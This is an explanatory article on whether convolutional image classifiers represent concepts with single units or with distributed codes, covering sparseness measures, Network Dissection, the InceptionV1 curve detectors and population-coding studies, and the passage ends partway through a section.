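# Single concept units or distributed codes: how convolutional image classifiers represent what they see

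## Units, codes and sparseness in an image classifier

A convolutional neural network is a program that recognises what a picture shows by passing it through a series of layers, each of which responds to small patterns in the output of the layer before. A convolutional image classifier returns one score for every class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "espresso". Engineers choose the layers and the list, but training determines what the hidden layers, those between the picture and the scores, respond to. Training adjusts millions of numbers in the network until the scores agree with the labels on a large collection of pictures.

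Researchers disagree about what the hidden layers represent. Some think that many components in these layers each stand for something a person could name, such as a dog's head or a lamp. Others think that a single component carries little information and that the network recognises things through combinations of components. Researchers have also used the theory of sparse coding to try to explain when nameable components should appear at all. Neuroscientists had a similar debate about the brain decades earlier, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

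### From pixels to class scores

A digital picture is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A filter is a much smaller grid of weights. The network places the filter over one patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant. It repeats this across the picture. The totals form a new grid, the filter's activation map, which has high values wherever the picture resembles the filter.

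Lecture slides from MIT illustrate this with a single row of ten pixels, 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0, and a filter with three weights, −1 1 −1. The filter fits over the row in eight positions, and the totals are −1, 0, −1, 0, −2, 1, −1, 0. The only positive total is where a lone bright pixel sits between two dark ones. The run of three bright pixels produces nothing above zero. The filter therefore detects isolated bright pixels, and it would find one anywhere in the row because its weights are the same at every position. The rectifier then replaces every negative number with zero, which leaves 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0.

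Real filters are larger. In ResNet-50, a classifier that researchers at Microsoft published in 2015 and many later experiments use, the first layer has 64 filters. Each covers 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, so it has 147 weights. A filter deeper in the network covers a patch of every map in the layer below it. Near the end of ResNet-50, a filter that spans 3 by 3 positions on 512 maps has 4,608 weights. One filter with its map is called a unit, or channel. Many papers call it a neuron, though that word is better kept for brain cells. Everyone agrees that even a unit that responded only to dogs' heads would compute its response from hundreds of units below it. The dispute is about what one can read from a layer.

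Between some layers the network also pools, replacing each small block of a map, often 2 by 2 values, with the block's largest value or its average. This shrinks the maps, and each later unit covers a larger area of the picture. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), a teaching tool for beginners, describes how trained networks usually extract simple features such as edges in early layers and more complex ones, such as car headlights, in later layers. The description "car headlights" already leans towards the first view, since a unit that responds to headlights may also respond to many other things.

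The last step turns maps into scores. The 1998 network used as an illustration in *Lecture 5* of a Stanford course (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) does this with several layers that have no filters, in which each unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. ResNet-50 uses a simpler method: it averages each of its last 2,048 maps into one number, then scores each class by a weighted sum of those numbers, with a separate set of weights for each class. A final function, the softmax, converts the scores into positive values that add up to one.

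Either view is consistent with this sum. A score of 6 for "dog" can come from one unit with a response of 3 and a weight of 2, or from thirty units, each with a response of 1 and a weight of 0.2. Training rewards only the score, however the network reaches it, so only experiments on trained networks can show which happens.

A unit produces a map of activations for each image, but most measures require a single number, so the experimenter takes either the maximum of the map or its mean. This choice matters in all such experiments. For example, a unit that responds strongly to one small dog in the corner of a street scene has a high maximum but a low mean.

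### Local, sparse and distributed codes

Suppose that each unit in a layer is either on or off. A code then assigns a pattern of on and off units to each item the layer represents. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) orders codes by the share of units that are on at any one time. In a local code, only one unit is on for each item, just as a computer keyboard has one key for each letter (leaving aside Shift and Control). In a dense distributed code, about half of the units are on for any item, as in the binary numbers that stand for letters inside the computer. Sparse codes lie between the two, with a small share of the units on.

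In this dispute, local and distributed codes differ in how many units one must read to tell what is present. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, call a code local if it has single neurons whose activity above some threshold indicates one particular thing and nothing else. They call it distributed if one must read several or many neurons to find out what is present. In an image classifier, a concept unit would be a unit whose activity above some threshold indicates one recognisable thing and nothing else. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, point out that a local code can have several units for the same item, as long as none of them helps represent another item.

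The number of possible patterns depends on how many units can be on at once. With 100 on-off units, there are 100 patterns if exactly one unit is on, 75,287,520 if exactly five are on, and 2 to the power of 100, about 1.3 × 10^30, if any number can be on. A code with exactly five of the 100 units on is both sparse and distributed. Each unit is on in 3,764,376 of the five-unit patterns, so knowing that a particular unit is on rules out 95% of them but does not identify which one is present.

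How much this counts against local codes depends on what the items are. If every distinguishable image needed its own unit, no network would be large enough. Johnson, Krouglova and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders*, drop an older model of decision-making with one neuron per stimulus, partly because such a mapping does not suit complex inputs like images. But if the items are the classes, the objection is weak. ResNet-50 usually sorts pictures into 1,000 classes and has 2,048 units in its last hidden layer, enough for two units per class. Its output layer is a local code by design, with one score for each label. Capacity is a concern again if the hidden layers must also represent the parts, textures, materials and backgrounds that help tell the classes apart.

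Földiák rates the three kinds of code on several other properties, set out here beside the figures for 100 units.

| Code | Patterns with 100 on-off units | Speed of learning from it | Generalisation | Interference | Tolerance of damage | Items at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 100 | very fast | none | none | none | unlimited |
| Sparse (five units on) | 75,287,520 | fast | good | controlled | high | several |
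| Dense distributed | about 1.3 × 10^30 | slow | good | strong | very high | one |

Reading a local code takes one connection, but reading a dense code means taking account of the whole population, and a weighted sum may not be enough. For example, no weighted sum followed by a threshold can turn an output on only when exactly one of two units is on. Each unit alone must push the total over the threshold, so both together will too, unless the total is already over it when neither is on. Foldiak and Endres note that a weighted sum can implement a larger proportion of all such input-output rules when the code is sparse. This matters for classifiers because their last step is a weighted sum. Training has to give the last hidden layer a code that such a sum can read, but the code need not have one unit per class.

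In theory, damage affects a local code most. If the only unit for "lamp" is removed, the network can no longer represent lamps, whereas a sum over a hundred equal contributions loses one hundredth of its strength when one unit fails. Földiák plays down this advantage of distributed codes, because two copies of a unit that works 99% of the time give 99.99% reliability if they fail independently, so a little duplication provides most of the protection. For the same reason, when switching off a unit in a network causes no visible harm, the code may be distributed, or it may be local with a duplicate unit.

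Interference arises when a layer has to represent two things at once, as it does for nearly every photograph. In a local code, two units come on and clearly identify the two items. In the five-unit code, two patterns with no unit in common switch on ten units, which contain 252 different sets of five. Two of these sets represent items that are present, and the other 250 would be what Földiák calls "ghost" items if the code used every possible pattern, which it seldom would. If a layer uses only 1,000 of the 75 million patterns, chosen at random, the expected number of ghosts is about 0.003. In a dense code, two random half-active patterns together switch on about three quarters of the units, and separating them again is hard. The superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer stores more features than it has units, relies on overlap causing little interference when few features are present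 at once.

The local code is clear but does not generalise, because what a later layer learns about one item carries over to another only where their patterns overlap, and in a local code they never do. *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, a critique from Lund University, makes a similar objection to sparse codes and treats their lower capacity for generalisation as their most serious drawback. Földiák's "good" in the table is therefore open to dispute, and a code with very little overlap must generalise little better than a local one.

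Overlap between the codes for two objects is useful only if it reflects properties they share. An object could be represented by five units chosen at random, or by five units that stand for its properties, such as fur, four legs or a tail. Földiák observes that the two codes would be equally sparse, but in the random one the pattern for "dog" would be no closer to "wolf" than to "teapot". A count of active units therefore cannot show that the units are concept units. The property code is also local for fur but distributed for dogs, so a layer's code can be called local or distributed only with respect to a particular concept.

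### Measuring how sparse a response is

Units in a real network are not on or off. After the rectifier their responses run from zero upwards, and a measure has to cope with a unit that responds strongly to a few images and faintly to many. The usual choice goes back to the neuroscientists Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls. In the form that Rolls and Treves (2011), in *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain*, give for a single neuron, it is

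a = (mean response)² / mean(response²)

where both means run over the set of images. If the responses are only ever 0 or 1, a is simply the share of images to which the unit responds. A low a thus means a sparse response, which is awkward, and its lowest possible value for N images is 1/N. Many papers turn it round and stretch it to run from 0 to 1, among them *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*, which compares artificial networks with recordings from the brain:

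sparseness = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/N)

Suppose a unit is shown ten images. If it gives a response of 1 to one image and 0 to the rest, its mean response is 0.1, which squares to 0.01, and its mean squared response is 0.1. So a is 0.1 and the sparseness is 0.9/0.9, or 1. If it responds equally to five images and gives 0 to the rest, a is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and the sparseness is 0.5/0.9, about 0.56. If it responds equally to all ten, a is 1 and the sparseness is 0. Doubling every response changes none of these values, and neither does changing which images the unit responds to. A unit that responds equally to five dogs therefore has the same sparseness, 0.56, as one that responds equally to five unrelated pictures. Class selectivity measures, which compare a unit's response to its preferred class with its response to the other classes, are meant to distinguish such units.

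A steady background response can greatly lower a unit's measured sparseness. Rolls and Treves describe a neuron in the visual cortex of a macaque that fired at 20 spikes per second with no picture on the screen. Over 68 pictures, its a was 0.69, which fell to 0.19 after they subtracted the background rate. On the stretched scale, the cell's sparseness rose from 0.31 to 0.82. Magyar and Collins object that the measure may mostly reflect variation among weak responses and miss a rare, strong one. Their objection holds in the extreme case of a unit that responds with 10 to one image and with 1 to each of 999 others. The unit's response identifies that one image without error, but its sparseness is only 0.07. The rectifier in a classifier can set weak responses to exactly zero, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

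The formula can measure two kinds of sparseness. In a table of responses with a row for each image and a column for each unit, applying the formula to a column gives lifetime sparseness, which is how few images that unit responds to. Applying it to a row gives population sparseness, which is how few units respond to that image. People often measure one and draw conclusions about the other, which is safe only under certain conditions.

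Suppose a layer of ten units processes ten images. The first unit responds equally to every image, and the other nine stay at zero. Only one unit in ten is active for each image, so every image has a population sparseness of 1, the highest possible value. But the active unit has a lifetime sparseness of 0, and the code conveys nothing about the image. (Lifetime sparseness is undefined for the nine silent units, because the formula divides zero by zero.) Foldiak and Endres mention the opposite case, in which all units respond identically. If all ten respond only to the third image, each has a lifetime sparseness of 1, but the third image activates the whole layer and has a population sparseness of 0.

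For on-off units, the share of units that are on, averaged over images, always equals the share of images that switch a unit on, averaged over units, because both count the same marks in the same table. In the first example both averages are one tenth, and neither shows that only one unit ever switches on. For graded responses, the two averages of a agree if the units' responses are uncorrelated, according to Rolls and Treves, who report a match at 0.77 for neurons in the macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of its visual system. This agreement is not guaranteed in a trained classifier, where some units may be copies of one another and others may never respond.

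### Where the dispute began

In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. As Rolls and Treves summarise it, fewer cells are active at each higher stage of a sensory system, and each stands for something more specific, until about 1,000 active "cardinal cells" represent a whole visual scene. One active cell would convey roughly as much as a word. Critics preferred to attack a cruder idea, the "grandmother cell", which fires when and only when its owner sees her grandmother. *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2018) traces the name to a joke that Jerome Lettvin told around 1969, about a neurosurgeon who deleted concepts from a patient's memory by destroying the right cells. Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed very similar "gnostic cells" two years earlier. Rolls and Treves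 reject cardinal cells because of recordings from monkeys. The macaque neuron with the high background rate responded best to three faces in profile, less to some other faces and hardly at all to most other pictures. With most such cells, it would be difficult to tell from one cell alone which face the animal had seen.

Recordings from people revived the idea. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) describes recordings from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had placed electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to locate the source of their seizures. Of 993 signals, some from one neuron and some from several together, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of these responded to different views of the same person, animal, building or object. One neuron fired for all seven photographs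 that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, but did not respond significantly to the other 80 pictures, including some of her with Brad Pitt. Another, in a different patient, fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. The researchers did not claim that each person has a single dedicated cell. Eight of the 51 signals responded to two different individuals or objects, and finding a picture that activates a cell among only about ninety suggests that other pictures would activate it too. Magyar and Collins later fitted a statistical model to newer recordings of the same kind and estimated that 93% of cells in the hippocampus, part of that region, respond to about 0.1% of pictures, so the cells that respond in such a session are far from typical. Testing one of these more selective cells directly would take thousands of pictures, more than any patient could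 view, whereas an experimenter can show a classifier a million images and record every unit's response to each.

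## The view that single units stand for concepts

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues at MIT (2014) tried roughly the neuroscientists' experiment on an image classifier instead of patients, using about 200,000 pictures instead of 87. The network had been trained only to classify scenes. Its training set, Places, contained 2.4 million photographs with 205 labels such as "bedroom" and "art gallery", none of which named an object in the picture. The network was an AlexNet, a 2012 design with five layers of filters and 256 units in the last of them.

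The researchers chose scenes because the objects in a scene largely define it, whereas it is hard to say in advance which parts a network should use to recognise an object. They described objects as a distributed code for scenes, because a bed or a lamp can appear in many kinds of room. So on this view, many hidden units each stand for something nameable, and the network combines them to reach its answer, without needing one unit per output class.

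They first checked that objects mattered to the network's answers. They took a picture that the network classified correctly and deleted one outlined object at a time until the network got the scene wrong. At each step they deleted the object whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene. The bed remained at the end in 87% of bedrooms, and the wall in only 28%. In bookstores, the bookcase remained in 96%.

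### Tracing what a unit responds to

A unit in AlexNet's last filter layer, after pooling, can respond to anything within a square of 195 by 195 pixels. To find which part of that square each unit used, Zhou and colleagues took the pictures that activated the unit most and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a different spot in every copy with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels. If covering a spot changed the unit's response a lot, the unit depended on what was there. They centred the maps of these changes on the unit's most active position and averaged them. The region that mattered was about 72 pixels wide on average.

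For each unit, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then viewed the active regions of the 60 pictures with the strongest responses. They named the common theme, marked the pictures that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six types, from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. A unit's precision is the share of pictures that fitted its theme. In each layer, about 60% of units had a precision above 75%.

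In the last layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, each to a different type. An AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs with 1,000 labels, had fewer units that detected objects, even though the labels it was trained on named objects.

Across objects, the number of units that detected an object correlated at 0.54 with how often it appeared in a set of scene photographs, and more strongly, at 0.84, with the number of scene types for which it was the most informative clue. This is good evidence that training produces object units because they help with the task. However, the workers saw only the strongest responses, and 115 units in the last layer did not detect objects. The researchers accepted that the network might also use textures or parts.

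Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, later asked raters whether human-written descriptions of this network's units were valid. The table gives the number of units whose descriptions the raters accepted, omitting the smaller groups for materials, parts and scenes.

| Filter layer | Units | Accepted description | Colour | Texture | Object | Object units as share of layer |
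|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 2% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 9% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 28% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 33% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 45% |

### Network Dissection

Later networks have too many units for people to name by hand. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the work with a five-step method that treats each unit as if it were meant to outline a concept in a picture, and scores how well it does so.

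1. Collect pictures in which people have already marked the concepts. The researchers merged five existing datasets into one, Broden, with 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. A pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".
2. Run every picture through the network and find a threshold for each unit, such that its response exceeds the threshold at only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures. Units with strong and weak responses thus get the same share of positions.
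3. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the picture. The last filter layer of AlexNet has a map of only 13 by 13 values, so the method fills in the pixels between them by interpolation. The pixels that reach the threshold form the unit's mask.
4. Compare the mask with the pixels that people labelled with a concept. The score is the intersection over union: the number of pixels in both, divided by the number in at least one of them, with both counts summed over the pictures.
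5. Call the unit a detector for the concept if the score exceeds 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, keep the highest.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 50,000 pixels over the whole collection, people have labelled 30,000 pixels as "lamp", and 8,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 50,000 + 30,000 − 8,000 = 72,000 pixels, so the score is 8,000/72,000, or about 0.11, which is high enough for the unit to count as a lamp detector.

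With the same two areas, an overlap of 3,077 pixels would have been enough to pass, so a unit could pass with about 94% of its mask on things other than lamps. The cut-off is still far above chance. If 50,000 pixels are 0.5% of the collection, the collection has 10 million pixels, and a mask placed at random would cover about 150 of the lamp pixels, roughly a twentieth of the overlap needed to pass. In their talk on *Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) gave the example of an AlexNet unit for cars with a score of 0.13. The best units for buses and airplanes in larger networks score above 0.25.

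Because every mask has about the same total area, the score also depends on how common a concept is. A unit's score cannot exceed 0.02 for a concept that fills 0.01% of all pixels, however well the unit detects it, or 0.025 for one that fills 20%. The actual limits differ somewhat because the sums leave out pictures that have no labels of the same type, such as pictures labelled only for texture when the concept is an object. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

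The threshold in the second step matters more. In the longer 2017 paper, Zhou and colleagues describe two units that match paintings and horses at the usual threshold. When they lowered the threshold, which enlarged the masks, both units matched "brown" best. They defend the strict threshold because it reveals what is specific about a unit. That is reasonable if the aim is to name the unit, but the name then describes only the unit's strongest responses.

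The researchers also asked human raters to judge both automatic and human-written labels, using only units that people had been able to describe. In AlexNet's last filter layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns. Some disagreements were about what to call the same pattern, as when the method labelled a unit "crosswalk" and a person had written "horizontal lines". In their course notes *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) warn that how a model represents things may not match the descriptions that researchers start with.

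### How many detectors, and where

The figures below for object detectors in the last filter layer come from *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a short 2017 paper by Zhou, Bau and Torralba. ResNet here means ResNet-152, which is deeper than ResNet-50 but has the same number of units in that layer.

| Network | Training set | Units | Object detectors | Different objects |
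|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 256 | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 |

The ResNets had about ten units for each object they detected, compared with two in the AlexNets, which complicates any experiment that removes one unit at a time. Training on scenes produced units for more kinds of object in both designs, though the ResNet trained on ImageNet had more detectors in total. Dog detectors were the most common in the networks trained on ImageNet, whose classes include many dog breeds.

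Counting all six types of concept, Zhou and colleagues found that ResNet detected the most different concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They acknowledge that this ranking favours large layers, and VGG came first when they divided by the number of units. Layer size alone does not explain the differences. Tripling AlexNet's last filter layer to 768 units produced many more concepts, but a further increase to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.

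The task a network is trained on clearly affects which concepts its units detect. The researchers also tested networks that learn without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or by predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. When the researchers retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls, but 139 of the 256 units in that layer kept their concept.

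A later version of the method replaced outlines drawn by people with outlines produced by a second network. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied it to a VGG-16 network trained on Places. Units in the last filter layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and eight colours. Units two layers earlier matched fewer kinds of object (28) but more parts (25).

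Unit 150 in the last filter layer matched airplanes, with a score of 0.09. The training labels included "runway" and "hangar", but not "airplane", and many pictures of hangars contain no airplane. Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet, which was not part of the network's training data. A single threshold on the unit's highest response separated the two airplane classes from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the share of airplane pictures above the threshold and the share of other pictures below it.

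This accuracy is impressive for a unit that nobody trained to find airplanes, and it is hard to explain as an accident of the scene photographs. But it still falls well short of a local code. If the unit correctly classified 85.6% of airplanes and 85.6% of other pictures, then in a set with one picture from each class, about two airplanes and 144 other pictures would exceed the threshold. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more airplanes.

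### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

Network Dissection examines thousands of units briefly, while a team at OpenAI spent months on ten units in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed an ambitious version of the view, in which networks consist of features that people can understand, these features correspond to directions in a layer (weighted combinations of its units), and a single unit is often the right direction to study. They called this speculative and conceded that some units respond to several unrelated things. But after thousands of hours studying units, they believed that the typical unit, or in some cases another direction, was understandable.

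Researchers chose curves as a test case because the field already agreed that first-layer units detect edges, but many doubted that later units detect ears or cars. Ten units in an early layer respond to curved boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit to a different orientation.

The team began with photographs from ImageNet, where the strongest responses reliably came from curves in the expected orientation. To check that a few striking pictures had not misled them, one member sorted more than 800 images for one unit by hand, without seeing how the unit had responded. The images were drawn evenly from all levels of response and sorted into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. Nearly all the strong responses were to curves. Weak responses were much more mixed, and they are far more common, since the unit is active in only 11% of cases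 and then usually faintly. Weighted by strength, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's activity. The team attributed the rest to noise and to faint curves that the person sorting had missed. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker for this large share of the activity.

A unit that responds to photographs containing curves may be detecting something that often appears with them. Many of the photographs that this unit responds to most strongly show clocks, so it might be a clock detector. The team therefore made its own test images. In feature visualisation, a program repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to increase a unit's response. This always produced a curve, and since the program made every change to raise the response, the curve itself must be driving the unit. The team also drew curves on plain backgrounds and varied one property at a time. Orientation and curvature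 changed the response a great deal, while colour and brightness hardly mattered. Straight lines and sharp corners produced only weak responses, so the units are unlikely to be ordinary edge detectors.

Next, the team rotated photographs that activated one of the units strongly. As a photograph turned, that unit's response fell and the response of the unit for the next orientation rose. The photograph still showed the same object, so the units were not responding to the object as such. Plotted against the angle, the ten responses form a row of overlapping bumps, known as tuning curves, that together cover most of the circle. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few learned directions, and found additional curve detectors that fill in earlier gaps and had not been apparent from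 single units. So even in the best case for single units, the layer does not represent every curve with a single unit.

All these tests examine only a unit's inputs and outputs, while the weights show how it computes its response. Each curve unit receives its main input from simpler curve and line units in earlier layers. The positive weights from an early curve unit of the same orientation lie along an arc, so the later unit responds most when short pieces of curve line up into a longer one. Olah and colleagues found no sign in the weights that anything else causes strong responses, although they could not explain many of the smaller weights.

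An explanation like this can sound right and still fail to produce the behaviour. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, therefore built curve detectors from scratch, setting the weights by hand according to their account of the algorithm. The artificial units' responses roughly matched those of the trained units over a range of radii and orientations, though the artificial units handled colour and texture less well. The account is detailed enough to build working curve detectors, but it could still be incomplete, because the trained units may do other things that tests with drawn curves do not reveal.

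Together, these findings are very strong evidence that at least some single units stand for something nameable, but much weaker evidence about how common such units are. Studying ten units took months, and curves are much simpler than dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues also describe a dog-head detector in a later layer, but their evidence for it is mainly feature visualisation and photographs. They consider this combination strong because feature visualisation establishes a causal link and the photographs show what the unit responds to in practice.

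### From matching a concept to using it

Suppose that Network Dissection labels a unit "snow" in a network that recognises ski resorts. It is tempting to conclude that the network recognises ski resorts partly by using this unit to detect snow. That conclusion depends on several claims:

- The unit's strongest responses fall on snow.
- Its response distinguishes snow from other things, at weak levels as well as strong ones.
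- Later layers use its response when they compute the score for "ski resort".
- The unit affects that score because of the snow, and not because of something else it responds to.

A match establishes only the first claim. The second needs a test of misses and false alarms, like the one for unit 150. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) ran such tests on units that Network Dissection had labeled object detectors, and found low hit rates and high false-alarm rates.

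The step from the second claim to the third and fourth matters most here, and measurements of the unit's responses alone cannot justify it. If a unit in ResNet's last filter layer had zero weight to every class, it would not affect any score, but its overlap with snow would be the same. Even if the weight is large, the strong responses need not contribute most, because the score depends on the average of the map. Suppose a map has 49 positions, and a unit responds with 10 at one position that shows a horse and with 0.5 at 40 positions that show brown earth. The horse contributes 10/49 to the average, about 0.2, and the earth contributes 20/49, about 0.4. Network Dissection would probably label this a horse unit, but two thirds of its average response comes from the brown earth.

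Supporters of the view can reasonably reply that training changes weights only to improve the scores, so a unit that finds lamps in a network with no lamp labels probably exists because finding lamps helps. The correlation of 0.84 between units and informative objects fits this, as does the lack of colour units in the network that never saw colour. The curve studies provide stronger evidence, since the units that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and other shapes made of curves, and their weights combine the curve units in the expected way. Bau and colleagues also found 80% fewer distinct concepts when they replaced AlexNet's units with random mixtures of them, so not every set of directions matches concepts as well as the single units do.

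But one of their own comparisons shows that accuracy does not depend on having many such units. They trained an AlexNet with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales the responses in each layer during training. It had significantly fewer detectors than the ordinary version, yet it named 50.5% of scenes correctly, compared with 50.0%. So a network with many detectors may still classify scenes mostly by other means.

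In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues asked whether a unit that responds to trees reflects "a spurious correlation" or plays a causal role. Answering this requires changing the unit and seeing how the scores change. They did this by switching units off, as did Zhou, Sun and colleagues in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018).

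## The view that classifiers rely on combinations of weakly selective units

The airplane unit in the VGG-16 scene network detects airplanes far better than chance, but it also responds to many other pictures. Supporters of the second view regard such units as normal. They think the network recognises airplanes accurately by combining evidence from many units, each unreliable by itself.

This view combines two claims. One is that most of the information about a class or concept lies in the joint activity of units, so reading it accurately takes many of them. The other is that each unit contributes to many classes or concepts. Neither claim implies the other. For example, a layer might have thirty noisy units that respond only to dogs, so that detecting dogs accurately would require all thirty even though each served a single class. Both claims are compatible with the existence of a few single-concept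 units.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) support this view in *Net2Vec* by arguing that a layer usually has far fewer units than the number of concepts a network may need to interpret a complex scene. AlexNet's last filter layer has 256 units, while Broden, the collection of labelled pictures behind Network Dissection, covers 1,197 concepts. If the layer represented all of them, it would have to use combinations of units. But a network trained to name 1,000 classes may ignore many of Broden's concepts, so the argument does not establish that the layer uses combinations.

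### How weak cues add up

Suppose a network must classify pictures by whether they show a dog, and half of them do. Each unit's response follows a bell curve across pictures, with a mean that is half a standard deviation higher when there is a dog. With one unit, the best rule is a threshold halfway between the two means. This rule is right 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Now add up the responses of n such units. The gap between the two means becomes n times as large. If the units vary independently of one another, the standard deviation of the sum grows only by the square root of n, so the gap measured in standard deviations is

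separation = 0.5 × √n

With 100 units the separation is 5, and a threshold halfway between the means is right 99.4% of the time, far more often than a threshold on any single unit.

Units in a real network are rarely independent. A bright picture, for example, may raise many responses at once, and adding more units does not average out a variation that they all share. If every pair of units has a correlation of ρ, both among the pictures with dogs and among those without, the formula becomes

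separation = 0.5 × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The separation cannot exceed 0.5/√ρ, however large n becomes. With a correlation of only 0.1, no number of units can give more separation than ten independent ones.

| Units | Correct, independent units | Correct, correlation 0.01 | Correct, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.9% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 10 | 78.5% | 77.6% | 71.7% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 77.6% |
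| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.4% |

This limit applies to units that all respond more when there is a dog. If one unit responds more when there is a dog and another responds less, but brightness raises both, subtracting one from the other removes the effect of brightness and keeps the evidence about dogs. A classifier's weights can be negative, so it can use correlations of this kind.

### How many units an object class needs

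Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, objected to judging units by the pictures that activate them most. A unit whose top ten pictures are all cats may still respond weakly to other cats, whereas a unit dedicated to cats should respond strongly to every cat and to nothing else. They ranked pictures by each unit's response and computed the unit's average precision, which reaches 1 only if every cat ranks above every picture without a cat.

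They applied this test to the 256 units in the last filter layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The pictures were single objects cut out of photographs from PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes. Each unit's response was the maximum of its map. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had a nearly dedicated unit. For most of the others, even the best five units picked out many wrong pictures well before they had picked out most of the right ones.

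Next, they counted the units that each class needed. They trained a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum, on all 256 units and ranked the units by the size of their weights. Then they trained new classifiers on only the top unit, the top two, the top three, the top five and so on. The table gives the number of units needed to reach half and 90% of the whole layer's average precision.

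| Class | Units for 50% | Units for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |
| Median of all 20 classes | 10 | 40 |

These counts are upper limits because the units with the largest weights are not always the best small group, and the researchers tried no sizes between 50 and 80 or between 80 and 100. Still, even the easiest class, people, needed 15 units to reach 90% of the full performance.

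To see whether classes shared units, Agrawal and colleagues compared the 50 most useful units for each class. Two classes would share about 20% of these units by chance. Most pairs had little overlap, although related classes shared more. The researchers took this as further evidence for a distributed code, but low overlap fits the claim that each class needs many units better than the claim that each unit serves many classes. Some sharing is unavoidable, because with 20 classes and only 256 units, each unit appears in about four lists on average.

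Most of the usable information was in which units were active, and where, rather than in how strongly they responded. Replacing every response above zero with 1 lowered the mean average precision for recognising which classes a whole photograph contained from 65.6% to 60.8% with the last filter layer, and from 74.1% to 73.7% with the last hidden layer. About 28% of the responses in the last filter layer were above zero.

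Results from the last hidden layer give more support to the single-unit view. After further training on the 20 PASCAL classes, one unit in that layer was enough to reach half of the full performance in 18 classes, and the median number of units needed for 90% fell from 36 to between seven and eight. A code can evidently become much more local near the output, especially for the classes that the network is trained to classify.

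A supporter of concept units could accept all of these figures and argue that recognising a bird may take 80 units because some stand for beaks, others for feathers and others for branches. Testing this requires checking whether individual units respond to such parts.

### Reading parts, materials and colours

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Discovering Internal Representations from Object-CNNs Using Population Encoding*, looked for object parts in the combined activity of a layer's units. The fourth pooling layer of VGG-16 has 512 units, which produce a list of 512 responses at each position. The researchers collected these lists from many pictures of one kind of object, such as cars, and rescaled them to the same length so that only the relative strengths of the responses mattered. They then sorted the lists into 512 clusters using k-means, a standard algorithm. The algorithm was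 given no information about parts, but many of the clusters grouped image patches that showed the same part, such as a tyre or a licence plate.

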